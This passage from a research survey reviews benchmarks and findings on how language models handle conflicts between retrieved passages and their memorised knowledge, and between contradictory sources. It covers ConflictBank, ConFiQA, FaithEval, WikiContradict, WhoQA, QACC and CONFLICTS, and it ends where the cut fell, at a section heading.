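Later researchers enlarged these collections or changed one part of the method. *CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains millions of passages that a language model wrote from Wikidata. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) returns to swapping names, but in text that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) includes, among other tests, false passages about school science. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) uses invented people, places and organisations.

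| Collection | Size | Quality checks |
|---|---|---|
| ConflictQA (Xie and colleagues) | 3,787 to 9,544 PopQA questions and 500 to 1,356 StrategyQA questions, depending on the model | Entailment classifier; the model must repeat its answer |
| MacNoise (Hong and colleagues) | Main tests on 256 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA | Manual audit of documents for 64 questions |
| ConflictBank (Su and colleagues) | 7,453,853 pairs of a claim and a passage; 553,117 questions with answers | Filter for refusals; entailment classifier; conflict classifier, over 95% accurate on 200 examples |
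| ConFiQA (Bi and colleagues) | Three sets of 6,000 questions | Rules for replacing aliases and inflected forms |
| FaithEval (Ming and colleagues) | 4,900 questions, about 1,000 of them counterfactual | LLM judge; human votes or string matching, depending on the task |
| Fictional entities (Schuster and colleagues) | 7,440 pairs of contradictory descriptions | One researcher checked every altered value |

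ConflictBank is so large that people can check only a tiny sample, so its quality depends on the classifiers. Su and colleagues trained the conflict-detection classifier on data from Xie and colleagues, so any quirks in that data may carry over to ConflictBank.

#### Conflicts with a cause

Su and colleagues also tried to represent different causes of conflict. For misinformation, they replaced the object of a true claim with another entity of the same type. For change over time, they added a future date, as in the claim that Elon Musk will be the CEO of Google in 2035. For ambiguity, they gave the subject a new description, so that the Elon Musk in the passage is a different man who went to another university. They then used Llama-3-70B to write evidence for each claim in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report.

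When the false passage was the only evidence, the models kept their original answers less often for the dated and ambiguous claims than for plain misinformation. The researchers conclude that subtle conflicts confuse models more. Another explanation is that these claims don't strictly contradict the models' original answers. Musk can run Tesla today and Google in 2035, and two men can share a name. If the question doesn't specify the date or the man, following the passage may be reasonable.

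#### Swapping names in text written by GPT-4

Bi and colleagues built the ConFiQA collection from facts about popular entities, which models are likely to remember. GPT-4 wrote a true description containing each fact, and a program then replaced the answer along with its aliases and inflected forms. The researchers started with a true text because they expected that a model asked to include a false fact would ignore or contradict it.

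One of the three sets has questions about a single altered fact. Questions in the other two require two to four steps of reasoning, with either one altered fact or several. For example, one passage states that the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American and that Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. The question is who leads Moore's country of citizenship, and the gold answer is Komšić.

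On the single-fact set, the memorization ratio was 29.4 percent for Llama2-7B, 55.3 percent for Llama3-8B and 82.5 percent for GPT-4o. On the set with several altered facts, GPT-4o's ratio was 94.8 percent. These ratios are far higher than those for the ChatGPT-written passages in ConflictQA, which fits the view of Xie and colleagues that models resist an altered name when the rest of the text was written around the true one. Exact match was near zero for almost every model because the models answered in full sentences.

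However, the ratio depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. For Qwen2-7B, it fell from 65.4 to 26.0 percent when Bi and colleagues presented the passage as somebody's opinion and told the model to rely on it. Models may often answer from memory because the prompt leaves unclear what the user wants. If a passage calls Komšić the president of the United States and the user hasn't said to take it at face value, correcting it is reasonable.

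#### Does stubbornness grow with size?

Longpre and colleagues found that larger models relied more on memorized answers, and later results with swapped answers mostly agree. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in the Llama2 and Vicuna families, and suggest that larger models are better at detecting incoherent text. On ConFiQA, Llama2-13B had a higher memorization ratio than Llama2-7B.

Two studies that used generated passages found no rise with model size. When Su and colleagues gave models one passage on each side, the ratio fell by about 5 points from Llama2-7B to Llama2-13B and by about 6 more from 13B to 70B. Xie and colleagues also tried one passage on each side, with PopQA questions, and the 7B and 70B versions of Llama2 both scored 58.4 percent. The rise with size may therefore be specific to swapped text, but this is only a guess because the studies also differ in their questions,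 prompts and number of passages.

#### False passages about school science

*FaithEval* builds its counterfactual task from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. A language model writes several paragraphs supporting a wrong option, for instance that a tree branch floats because wood is magnetic. *FaithEval* accepts a passage only if it contains every word of the wrong option. This test is loose, but people who read a sample of the passages picked the wrong option, as intended, 95 percent of the time.

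GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the questions correctly closed-book. When it was given the false passages and told to use only the information provided, it gave the passage's answer 47.5 percent of the time. That false answer is the one scored as correct in the second condition, so the 49-point gap isn't a loss of knowledge.

The FaithEval passages are coherent, long and written to persuade, yet GPT-4o often rejected them, which limits the conclusion that models readily accept coherent evidence. Models may accept a false passage about who produced a 1963 film more readily than one about the properties of wood, because the properties of wood appear in far more of the texts they were trained on. The 50 resistant cases that Xie and colleagues read also suggest this explanation.

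FaithEval has two other tasks, built by altering passages from ten existing datasets. One removes the answer from the passage. The other places an altered passage next to the original, and the model should report the conflict. Three crowd workers judged each item in the conflict task, and Ming and colleagues kept the items that a majority accepted. Most models answered about as well from the altered passage alone as from the original. Command R, for example, scored 88 percent on the altered passages and 81 percent on the originals. The altered text was therefore clear enough, so failures to report a conflict must have come from having to compare the two passages.

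#### Entities that don't exist

All these collections have to account for what the model learned in training. Schuster and colleagues avoided the problem by taking 373 fictional entities from an earlier dataset, NeoQA, and changing one attribute at a time, such as a person's date of birth or an organisation's headquarters. They shifted numbers by up to 20 percent or by a fixed amount, and used a language model to generate alternatives for many other values. One researcher then removed very implausible alternatives, such as a married child, and the team excluded proper names that have an English Wikipedia article.

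The model sees both versions as plain tables, which removes differences in writing style, and each pair appears in both orders. Since the model can't remember either value, a preference must come from something else in the prompt. The researchers attach sources to the tables and measure how much the probability of each answer changes. The 13 models tested generally preferred answers from government sources and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

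This effect is hard to isolate with real entities, because a model might favour the newspaper's version only for its familiarity. Tests with fictional entities, however, can show how a model handles an inter-context conflict but not a context-memory conflict.

### The argument from experimental control

The main case for synthetic conflicts is that they let a researcher change one thing at a time. *FIDES* argues that if the researcher keeps the same passage and edits only the answer in it, the quality of the search can't affect the result.

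In the same paper, the researchers use this control to test FIDES, a decoding method that runs a model with and without the passage and strengthens the passage's influence on words where the two runs disagree. On 8,000 swapped items from Natural Questions, FIDES raised the share of answers that matched the altered passage from 70.2 to 88.2 percent for LLaMA3-8B. Both figures come from the same model, questions and passages, so the gain must be due to the change in decoding. The researchers caution that FIDES makes a model follow its evidence just as closely when that evidence is false.

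With synthetic data, the researcher also knows which passages are false and what answer each supports, and a program can produce thousands of items with little effort. Hong and colleagues add that nobody knows how much misleading information a real system will encounter, since the amount varies by source and over time. With synthetic passages, they could set the proportion and measure how accuracy changed.

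Entity substitution changes only the answer, but the new answer can clash with the surrounding text, so the edit may also make the passage less coherent. A language model can restore coherence by rewriting the passage, but it may also change the length, tone and amount of supporting detail. Rewriting therefore makes the passage more realistic but gives less control over what changes. For its PopQA and TriviaQA items, *FIDES* compromises by having GPT-4 rewrite only the words that contain the answer and keep the form of the sentence. People then check that the result is plausible.

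*ConflictRAG* used GPT-4o to insert conflicts into 375 of 500 items from Natural Questions: 150 factual, 125 about dates and 100 of opinion. A human check of 100 items found that 91 percent of the insertions had worked. The paper still warns of "distribution bias and injection artifacts" and treats the set as supplementary. It bases its main conclusions on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and ConflictQA. It describes both benchmarks as naturally occurring, although ChatGPT wrote the contrary passages in ConflictQA.

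## Real passages that contradict a model's own answer

Researchers can study context-memory conflicts without altering passages. They ask a model questions closed-book, keep the ones it gets wrong, and supply a genuine passage containing the right answer. Kortukov and colleagues designed their test this way because people who add retrieval to a model usually want to correct or extend its knowledge. Entity substitution tests the reverse case, in which a false passage contradicts a correct answer from the model.

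### Finding the conflicts

Kortukov and colleagues used six existing datasets, each of which pairs questions with passages that contain the answers. Their procedure has three stages:

1. **Closed-book answers.** The model answers every question without a passage, after seeing a few examples of the expected format.
2. **Filtering.** The researchers drop the answers that BEM, the trained answer-matching classifier, accepts as correct. A second classifier checks whether the passage entails each remaining answer, meaning that the answer follows from the text. If it does, they drop that answer too.
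3. **Open-book answers.** The model answers again with the passage in the prompt, and the researchers sort the results into correct updates, retained answers and incorrect updates.

The entailment filter removes answers that are vague or incomplete but don't contradict the passage. Suppose the question is when the US declared war on Germany, and the model answers "1917". A scorer might reject this because the gold answer is April 6, 1917, but the passage supports it, so there is no conflict. The filter removed 303 of 7,219 wrong answers for Llama2-7B on Natural Questions, and the share removed ranged from about 2 to 9 percent across all models and datasets.

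The table shows how many questions remained as conflicts and how often three of the models then kept their wrong answers. The conflict shares for GPT-3.5 are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Dataset | Conflict share: Llama2-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5 | Wrong answer retained: Llama2-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54% | 39% | 31% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
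| SQuAD | 67% | 57% | 57% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| NewsQA | 82% | 78% | 80% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| TriviaQA | 33% | 15% | 10% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 12.0% |
| SearchQA | 27% | 14% | 10% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| HotpotQA | 69% | 57% | 53% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The conflict share mostly falls as models learn more, since only questions that a model gets wrong count towards it. Kortukov and colleagues expect this to limit their method. To test stronger models, researchers will need more obscure or specialised questions.

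### How often models kept the wrong answer

The three models in the main experiments (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B) kept their wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore contradictory documents is not a significant practical problem. On average, Llama2-7B and Mixtral each gave the correct answer about 77 percent of the time and switched to a different wrong answer about 21 percent of the time.

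The 21 percent figure overstates how often the models misread the passage. The researchers checked 100 of Mixtral's incorrect updates by hand and found that about two thirds were not misreadings. The rest included 12 errors in reading tables and 13 cases where the model picked the wrong phrase from the passage. If the sample is representative, Mixtral misread the passage in perhaps 7 or 8 percent of its Natural Questions conflicts.

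GPT-3.5's 12 percent on TriviaQA stands out mainly because the model had fewer wrong answers to begin with. It kept a wrong answer on about 92 questions out of 766 conflicts, while the much weaker Llama2-7B did so on about 87 out of 2,555, or 3.4 percent. Some of these questions may have faulty reference answers, which would remain in the test however accurate the model was.

### When the passage also contains the wrong answer

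When Kortukov and colleagues read the retained cases, they noticed that the model's wrong answer often appeared somewhere in the passage. In one example, the question is who the main performer was at "this year's halftime show". According to the passage, Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model answered Beyoncé both from memory and after reading the passage.

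When Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer after reading the passage, that answer appeared in the passage in 32 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 5 to 28 percent of all conflicts. Its presence raised the chance that the model would keep the wrong answer by 4 to 11 percentage points. On Natural Questions, this works out to the model keeping its wrong answer roughly 9 percent of the time when the passage contained it and under 1 percent when it didn't. The researchers call this effect parametric bias.

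The correlation alone doesn't prove that memory is responsible, because a passage that names several performers is harder to read correctly than one that names only Coldplay. A careless reader with no memory of the event might also pick Beyoncé. The researchers therefore ran two interventions.

In the first, they masked the remembered answer by replacing its first token (a word or part of a word) with a space. Retention on Natural Questions fell from 1.4 to 0.7 percent for Llama2-7B and from 1.7 to 0.8 percent for Mixtral. But the share of correct answers didn't rise, and on most datasets it fell slightly, so the models had largely replaced one wrong answer with another. The researchers take this as a sign that weak reading causes some of the failures.

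In the second, they added the remembered answer to the prompt after the passage, labelled "Unrelated text". One question asks which radio station besides BBC Radio 5 will broadcast a game. The passage gives the answer, and the line below it reads "Unrelated text: talkSPORT", which was the model's closed-book answer. This line had a much larger effect than masking:

| Model and dataset | Retained before | Retained after | Correct before | Correct after |
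|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Natural Questions | 1.4% | 12.5% | 79.6% | 70.1% |
| Llama2-7B, SQuAD | 0.4% | 12.0% | 90.3% | 77.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, TriviaQA | 6.2% | 16.1% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 1.7% | 3.3% | 84.0% | 75.1% |

The GPT-3.5 result suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 8.9 points when the line was added, but the remembered answer accounted for only 1.6 of those points. The rest went to other wrong answers, as if the line had mostly made errors more likely in general. The paper reports no control that adds a different wrong answer of the same type, such as a radio station the model hadn't named, which would be needed to isolate the effect of memory. The results are therefore strong evidence that adding a wrong answer to the prompt does harm, but weaker evidence that a remembered one does more harm than any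 other.

Memorized facts can also interfere with a model's reading without appearing in its answers. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on documents rewritten with fictitious details. The models did worse on these than on the originals, but their wrong answers rarely matched the original facts. Counting only answers that repeat memorized facts would miss most of this drop in performance.

Parametric bias may be more common with full web pages than with short passages, because an article about a current office-holder often names earlier ones. Kortukov and colleagues checked this on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. Four models' closed-book answers appeared on the source page 23 to 33 percent of the time, and about half of those answers were wrong. The bias was smaller in larger models and after fine-tuning, but it did not disappear. The added line raised retention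 by an average of 7.9 points across the datasets for Llama2-7B, 4.8 for Llama2-70B and 4.3 for a fine-tuned Llama2-7B.

### Counting ignorance as contradiction

Yuan and colleagues use a simpler rule to find conflicts in unaltered data. They score the model's closed-book answer against the gold answer and label the question a conflict if F1 is below 0.5. They don't check whether the answer contradicts the passage. The resulting shares are much higher:

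| Model | Natural Questions | SQuAD | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 81.91% | 84.18% | 40.31% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 76.79% | 82.06% | 39.43% |
| FLAN-T5-3B | 88.07% | 92.30% | 36.11% |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 85.80% | 90.55% | 33.23% |
| OPT-6.7B | 99.34% | 97.48% | 94.98% |
| OPT-13B | 97.21% | 95.41% | 88.91% |

OPT-6.7B's shares mostly reflect missing knowledge, most clearly on StrategyQA. Its questions are true-or-false, so guessing should get about half of them right. OPT-6.7B got only 5 percent right, probably because it mostly failed to give a usable answer. Under this rule, blanks, refusals and wild guesses all count as conflicts. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model that answers wrongly lacks the knowledge in the passage. But a model can lack a fact without holding a belief incompatible with it, and only such a belief could lead it to resist the passage.

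The F1 threshold also misclassifies some questions. If the gold answer is "Germany" and the model correctly answers "The US fought against Germany", F1 is only 0.4 and the question counts as a conflict. A wrong date that shares two of its three words with the gold answer passes the threshold, so the question counts as free of conflict.

Which questions count as conflicting depends on the model, so two models tested on "the conflicting part of Natural Questions" answer different questions. For OPT-6.7B, the non-conflicting part contains only about 26 of some 4,000 questions, too few for a reliable score. The two parts also differ in difficulty. With the passage in the prompt, LLaMA2-13B's exact match was 73 percent on its non-conflicting questions and 38 percent on its conflicting ones. Contradiction may account for some of this gap, but questions that a model fails closed-book are also likely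 to have more obscure subjects and more awkwardly worded gold answers.

The two papers' figures for Llama2-7B on Natural Questions, 54 and 82 percent, differ by 28 points. The entailment filter explains only about 2 of those points, because BEM had already scored 44 percent of the closed-book answers as correct. The rest must come from the scorer, the prompt and the selection of questions.

#### Guesses and firm beliefs

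The stricter procedure doesn't solve the problem either. If a model doesn't know what disease Tesla had and guesses malaria, the guess still contradicts the passage and passes both filters. The model will probably abandon it readily, which lowers the measured retention rate. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar effect with synthetic conflicts. Some small models almost never gave a book's true author when the prompt named a false one, but they couldn't name the true author closed-book either.

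*ParamMute* tries to exclude guesses from its CoFaithfulQA collection, which is built from the same six datasets. The model answers each question five times, and the researchers keep the question only if one answer appears at least three times. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus must then both judge that this answer conflicts with the passage. About 40 percent of the Natural Questions items failed the consistency test, and 19 percent of the original items remained as conflicts. On NewsQA, 70 percent failed and 21 percent remained. Llama2-7B's 82 percent on NewsQA in the earlier study therefore probably consisted mostly of guesses, as one might expect when questions are about particular news articles.

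Firm answers were harder to change. With a plain prompt, LLaMA3-8B gave its old wrong answer in 6.8 percent of cases on SQuAD and 14.4 percent on Natural Questions, with the other four datasets in between. These rates are several times those reported by Kortukov and colleagues, although the model, prompt and scoring also differ. A comparison within *ParamMute* is more informative. When the model's most frequent answer had appeared only once in five attempts, the model repeated it 3 percent of the time after reading the passage, and this rate rose as its answers became more consistent. A low average can therefore hide a much higher rate for errors a model makes consistently.

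Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, go further and sample each model 100 times per question, using 20 rewordings. They then use statistical tests to place the model's knowledge in one of five states:

- **Consistent correct:** one answer clearly leads, and it is right.
- **Conflicting correct:** several answers tie for the lead, and one of them is right.
- **Absent:** no answer leads, or most responses are invalid.
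- **Conflicting wrong:** several answers tie for the lead, and all are wrong.
- **Consistent wrong:** one answer clearly leads, and it is wrong.

By this standard, only a consistently wrong answer is a clear case of one belief contradicting the passage. Shortening the passage while keeping its key content helped models reach the right answer from every state except the consistently wrong one. Adding source details and an instruction to trust the source over memory worked better on the consistently wrong answers. The tests used three-option questions, so the results may not apply directly to free answers.

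A model may have the right answer stored in its weights even if it consistently gives a wrong one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open-weight models gave an outdated answer although the researchers could elicit the newer fact by other means. Adding a date to the prompt brought out the newer fact in 61 to 81 percent of these cases. When such a model corrects its answer after reading an up-to-date passage, the passage may be triggering recall of a fact the model already stored.

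### Why the results differ from those with altered passages

Longpre and colleagues found retention rates of up to 20 percent on Natural Questions and 75 percent on NewsQA, while Kortukov and colleagues found rates of 1.4 and 0.8 percent for Llama2-7B. Kortukov and colleagues attribute the gap to their realistic setup, but the two studies differ in several ways besides the use of real passages.

One difference between the studies is the model's training. The T5 model that Longpre and colleagues used mostly repeated answers from its fine-tuning, and its memorization ratio was only 1.5 percent on new questions with new answers. The ratio for Llama2-7B, calculated from its 1.4 percent retained and 79.6 percent correct answers, is 1.7 percent. The contrast therefore nearly disappears on unfamiliar Natural Questions items, even though one study used altered passages and the other used real ones.

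The instructions also differ. Kortukov and colleagues tried 30 wordings on training data and chose the one that gave the highest accuracy with the passage. For Natural Questions, the chosen wording was an instruction to extract the answer directly from the context. This is sensible for a retrieval system, but it also specifies which source the model should follow. In *ParamMute*, presenting the passage as somebody's opinion and asking for that person's view cut retention on Natural Questions from 14.4 to 8.2 percent, though it also reduced the share of correct answers.

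Newer models may also explain some of the contrast. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five recent models a single false sentence about the subject of a PopQA question, such as one naming the wrong director or author. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent, so a model can have a very low retention rate even with entirely synthetic text. When the models had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to 85.1 percent for Claude and 84.0 percent for GPT-5.5. All five models were also less likely to follow the false sentence when the subject was well known.

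The model's age can't explain everything, because large differences remain even with the same model. LLaMA3-8B had an average memorization ratio of 14.9 percent on the real passages in CoFaithfulQA and 59.8 percent on ConFiQA, where a program had swapped the names. But the passages in CoFaithfulQA are also true and correct the model's errors, while those in ConFiQA are false and contradict well-known facts. A model might reasonably keep its own answer more often when a passage contradicts a well-known fact, whether the passage is real or altered.

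*HealthContradict* (2025), a biomedical benchmark, separately measures the share of closed-book errors that remain errors after the model sees a correct passage and the share of correct answers that become wrong after it sees an incorrect one. The first measure is broader than retention of the original answer if a question has many possible answers, because it also counts switches to a new wrong answer. By that definition, Llama2-7B's average failure rate in the study by Kortukov and colleagues would be about 23 percent instead of 1.6 percent.

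To separate the effect of real text from the effect of correcting an error, a test would have to change only one of them. Researchers could take questions that a model consistently answers wrong and supply each true passage in two versions, one unaltered and one with the right answer replaced by a new false one. The model's original answer would be the same in both conditions. If it dropped that answer equally often in both, the low retention rates would have little to do with the passages being genuine.

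## Real sources that contradict each other

When a single true passage corrects a model's error, the passage contains the one right answer. When two real passages contradict each other, the right response may be to choose one answer, report both, or explain why they differ. Several benchmarks include these inter-context conflicts, drawn from Wikipedia and search results.

### Contradictions that Wikipedia's editors tagged

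Wikipedia editors who notice a contradiction can attach a tag asking others to fix it. To build WikiContradict, Hou and colleagues collected about 1,200 articles with such tags in February 2024. They examined 261 tags, reading the article and, where necessary, its edit history and discussion page, and judged that 130 marked real contradictions. For each of these, they copied the two contradictory passages, edited them lightly so that each made sense alone, and wrote at least one question that the passages answer differently. This took about 30 minutes per tag and produced 253 questions.

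One question is "How many survivors were there after the Sinking of the RMS Lusitania?" The first passage gives 761 survivors out of 1,266 passengers and 696 crew. The second reports that 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard were killed, which leaves 764 survivors, so the two gold answers are 761 and 764. (The passages also differ on how many people were aboard, since the first passage's figures add up to 1,962.) Hou and colleagues call this conflict implicit because the reader has to calculate to find it. The conflict over the Chartreuse monks is explicit because each passage states its number.

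Each model receives the question in five ways:

1. With no passage.
2. With the first passage only, so that the correct answer is 761.
3. With the second passage only, so that the correct answer is 764.
4. With both passages and a request for a short answer.
5. With both passages and a further instruction to reflect the whole context, even if the answer contains contradictory information.

With the last two prompts, a response counts as correct only if it reports that the sources disagree, so "761" alone is partially correct. "There were 761 and 764 survivors" is incorrect because it treats both numbers as true. Models sometimes made this mistake. One wrote that Paul McCole was born on both 1 and 10 February 1972. Exact match can't score two-sided answers, so the researchers graded responses to 48 of the questions by hand. The table shows the percentage they judged correct.

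| Model | First passage only | Second passage only | Both passages | Both, with instruction | Explicit conflicts, with instruction | Implicit conflicts, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92.7 | 82.9 | 2.1 | 20.8 | 26.7 | 11.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 97.6 | 92.7 | 4.2 | 14.6 | 16.7 | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-70b | 87.8 | 90.2 | 4.2 | 22.9 | 26.7 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3-70b | 95.1 | 92.7 | 10.4 | 43.8 | 60.0 | 17.6 |
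| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 97.6 | 87.8 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

Without the extra instruction, the models mostly answered from one passage and ignored the other. But the prompt asked for a short answer, and a single number is a reasonable reply. The low scores therefore reflect the models' default behavior more than their ability.

The instruction increased Llama-3-70b's correct responses from 5 to 21. GPT-4's rose from 3 to 5, which is too small a change to support a conclusion. Hou and colleagues think GPT-4 improved so little because it tends to rely on its own memory, as it also seemed to do when it had only the second passage.

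When the prompt asked directly about contradictions, GPT-4 identified and explained them in 90 percent of cases and Llama-3-70b in 77 percent. But the models often made up a conflict in a control where the researchers had edited the passages to remove the contradictions. GPT-4 confirmed that these passages agreed in only 44 percent of cases, Llama-3-70b in 48 percent and Llama-2-70b in 13 percent. Asking directly about contradictions evidently leads models to report them whether or not they exist. The milder instruction to reflect the whole context did much less harm, since all five models still answered 85 to 90 percent of questions correctly when the passages agreed.

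#### Explicit and implicit conflicts

Most of Llama-3-70b's improvement came from explicit conflicts, where its score rose from 13.3 to 60.0 percent. On implicit conflicts it rose from 5.9 to 17.6 percent, a gain of only two questions. When an LLM judge graded answers to all 253 questions, both models scored higher on explicit conflicts than on implicit ones (55.9 versus 28.3 percent for Llama-3-70b, and 19.3 versus 7.6 percent for GPT-4).

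Some of this gap arises because questions like the Lusitania one require arithmetic or inference even when the passages agree. On the edited, consistent passages, Llama-3-70b correctly answered 96.7 percent of the questions from the explicit group and 82.4 percent of those from the implicit group. The gap was about 14 points without a conflict and 42 with one, so implicit conflicts do seem harder to handle, although the sample is small.

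### Different people with the same name

Two passages can give different answers to a question without either being wrong. *Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) introduces WhoQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia articles about people, places and other entities that share a name. A program groups the entities by name, picks a property that Wikidata lists for every entity in the group, and fills in a question template. One question asks for George Washington's occupation and comes with passages about the first US president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. Two annotators checked that each passage supported its answer and could discard any question with a faulty passage. This left 5,152 questions, with an average of 3.25 different answers each. A response is correct only if it includes every answer to the question.

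The researchers tested 11 models with one passage at a time, with all the passages together, and with all the passages plus a notice that they conflict. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models.

| Model | One passage | All passages | All passages, conflict announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.2 | 72.4 | 71.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97.1 | 53.7 | 64.2 |
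| GPT-3.5 | 97.9 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9 | 28.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 95.5 | 9.9 | 51.9 |

A model that has to find several answers has more chances to miss one, but this explains only a small part of the drop in scores. If GPT-3.5 had read each passage as accurately as it did when given that passage alone, it would have found every answer about 90 percent of the time.

GPT-3.5 lost many of its points by declining to answer. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 responses per model to questions where the model had missed every answer, and GPT-3.5 had declined in 99 percent of them. It often pointed out that several people had the same name and asked which one the user meant, which some users would welcome. Qwen1.5 72B declined in only 8 percent and often just picked one person, which is more likely to mislead, but the scoring rule gives both responses zero.

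Most models did considerably better with the announcement, but that prompt also included worked examples, so the gain can't be credited to the announcement alone. The two Llama 3 models changed little because they already tried to list every answer.

### Search results for factual questions

The WikiContradict and WhoQA questions were written to fit a known disagreement, but Liu and colleagues started with existing questions. For their dataset QACC (Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts), they took questions that an earlier dataset, AmbigQA, had labelled unambiguous, and retrieved up to ten Google results for each. One crowd worker per question identified the different answers, marked which results supported each, and chose the correct one. Workers first had to pass an exam, which 12 of 41 did.

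QACC has a single gold answer for each question, so the researchers could score answers with exact match and F1. The table gives few-shot scores on the 813 test questions, about 207 of which have conflicting search results.

| Model | EM, conflicting | EM, not conflicting | F1, conflicting | F1, not conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.5 | 54.1 | 59.3 | 70.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.8 | 53.1 | 53.8 | 67.9 |
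| Phi-3 Medium | 42.5 | 52.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |

(The paper names the first model as GPT-4o in its results but as GPT-4o-mini in its description of the experiment.)

All three models scored 10 to 17 points lower in exact match on the conflicting questions. The conflicting results may not explain the whole drop, because the gold answers are also less certain when sources disagree. One of the researchers checked 50 of the workers' annotations and disagreed with the chosen answer in six. If most of those six were for conflicting questions, some of the models' apparent errors would be errors in the labels.

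Telling the models to expect contradictions made little difference here. Telling them to follow the majority when results conflicted raised exact match on the conflicting questions by about two points for Claude 3 Sonnet and Phi-3 and lowered it by about two for GPT-4o, a change of only four or five questions. A prompt to find and ignore "perturbed" passages lowered exact match by more than four points for Claude 3 Sonnet and more than three for GPT-4o, perhaps because nobody had tampered with these results.

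The contrast with WikiContradict makes sense because a warning can get a model to mention a second answer it has already read, but provides no evidence about which answer is right. Following the majority doesn't settle the matter either, since only 29 percent of the conflicting questions had an answer that at least half of the results supported. Even so, the workers cited majority support more often than any other reason for their choice.

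### Why the sources disagree

Cattan and colleagues built their CONFLICTS benchmark from 458 queries in existing datasets, including QACC, with an average of 9.2 search results per query. The desired response depends on why the sources disagree. Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently labelled the type of conflict and discussed their differences, and then a third reviewed the result.

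| Type | Queries | Example | Desired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | The Titanic set sail on "10th April 1912" or in "April 1912" | A direct answer |
| Complementary information | 115 | The biggest airport by land area, and the biggest by passenger numbers | Both answers, not presented as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Whether fasting is good for people with diabetes | A neutral summary of each side |
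| Outdated information | 62 | 35, 37 or 38 countries have legalised same-sex marriage | The most recent figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | Season 5 of *Prison Break* came out on 4 April or 30 May 2017 | The correct date only |

The label "misinformation" covers mistakes as well as deliberate falsehoods. In the *Prison Break* example, another search result shows that the last episode aired on 30 May, so the faulty source probably gave the season's end date as its start date. Cattan and colleagues suggest that they found only five such cases because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Many synthetic benchmarks, by contrast, consist entirely of false passages.

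A model that always reported both answers would do well on WikiContradict but poorly on much of CONFLICTS, where it should discard outdated figures and obvious errors. On CONFLICTS, with an ordinary prompt, the share of suitable responses ranged from 59.4 percent for Gemma 3 27B to 68.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on. An LLM judge assigned these scores, and it agreed with human judgments on 89 of 100 examples, so differences of a few points aren't very meaningful.

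Gemini's main weakness was conflicting opinions, where only 36.2 percent of its responses were suitable. Models often gave only one viewpoint or leaned strongly towards it. When Gemini had to classify the disagreement before answering, its share of suitable responses on these queries rose to 73.3 percent, but its score on queries with no conflict fell slightly, from 78.4 to 74.7 percent.

When the prompt included the correct type of disagreement, scores rose by an average of 24 points across models. The models can evidently write a suitable response when given the type, but they often fail to identify it themselves. The most accurate model identified it correctly 65.3 percent of the time.

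#### Where the boundaries lie

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a conflict. Cattan and colleagues classify differences in precision, such as the two Titanic dates, as "no conflict". *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* makes differences in granularity one of its six conflict types. It groups them with ambiguity and differing perspectives as cases that need a balanced summary, and treats the other three types (misinformation, changes over time and contradictions that require inference) as having one verifiable answer. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which at least one document must support a claim and at least one must contradict it.

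*Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) compares tables in Wikipedia with entries in Wikidata and finds cases that are hard to classify without further research. Wikipedia gives the elevation of Dakar as 22 metres and Wikidata gives it as 10, perhaps because the figures refer to different places in the city. One source dates the finale of the television series *Designated Survivor* to 2018 and the other to 2019. Both dates were correct at some point, because the series was renewed after it had seemed to be over.

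The amount of text an annotator sees can also change the label. Cattan and colleagues found that Google's short snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. In the full articles, these dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car, so the researchers used longer extracts from the pages. QACC uses the snippets, so some of its conflicts might disappear if readers had the whole article.

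### How often sources disagree

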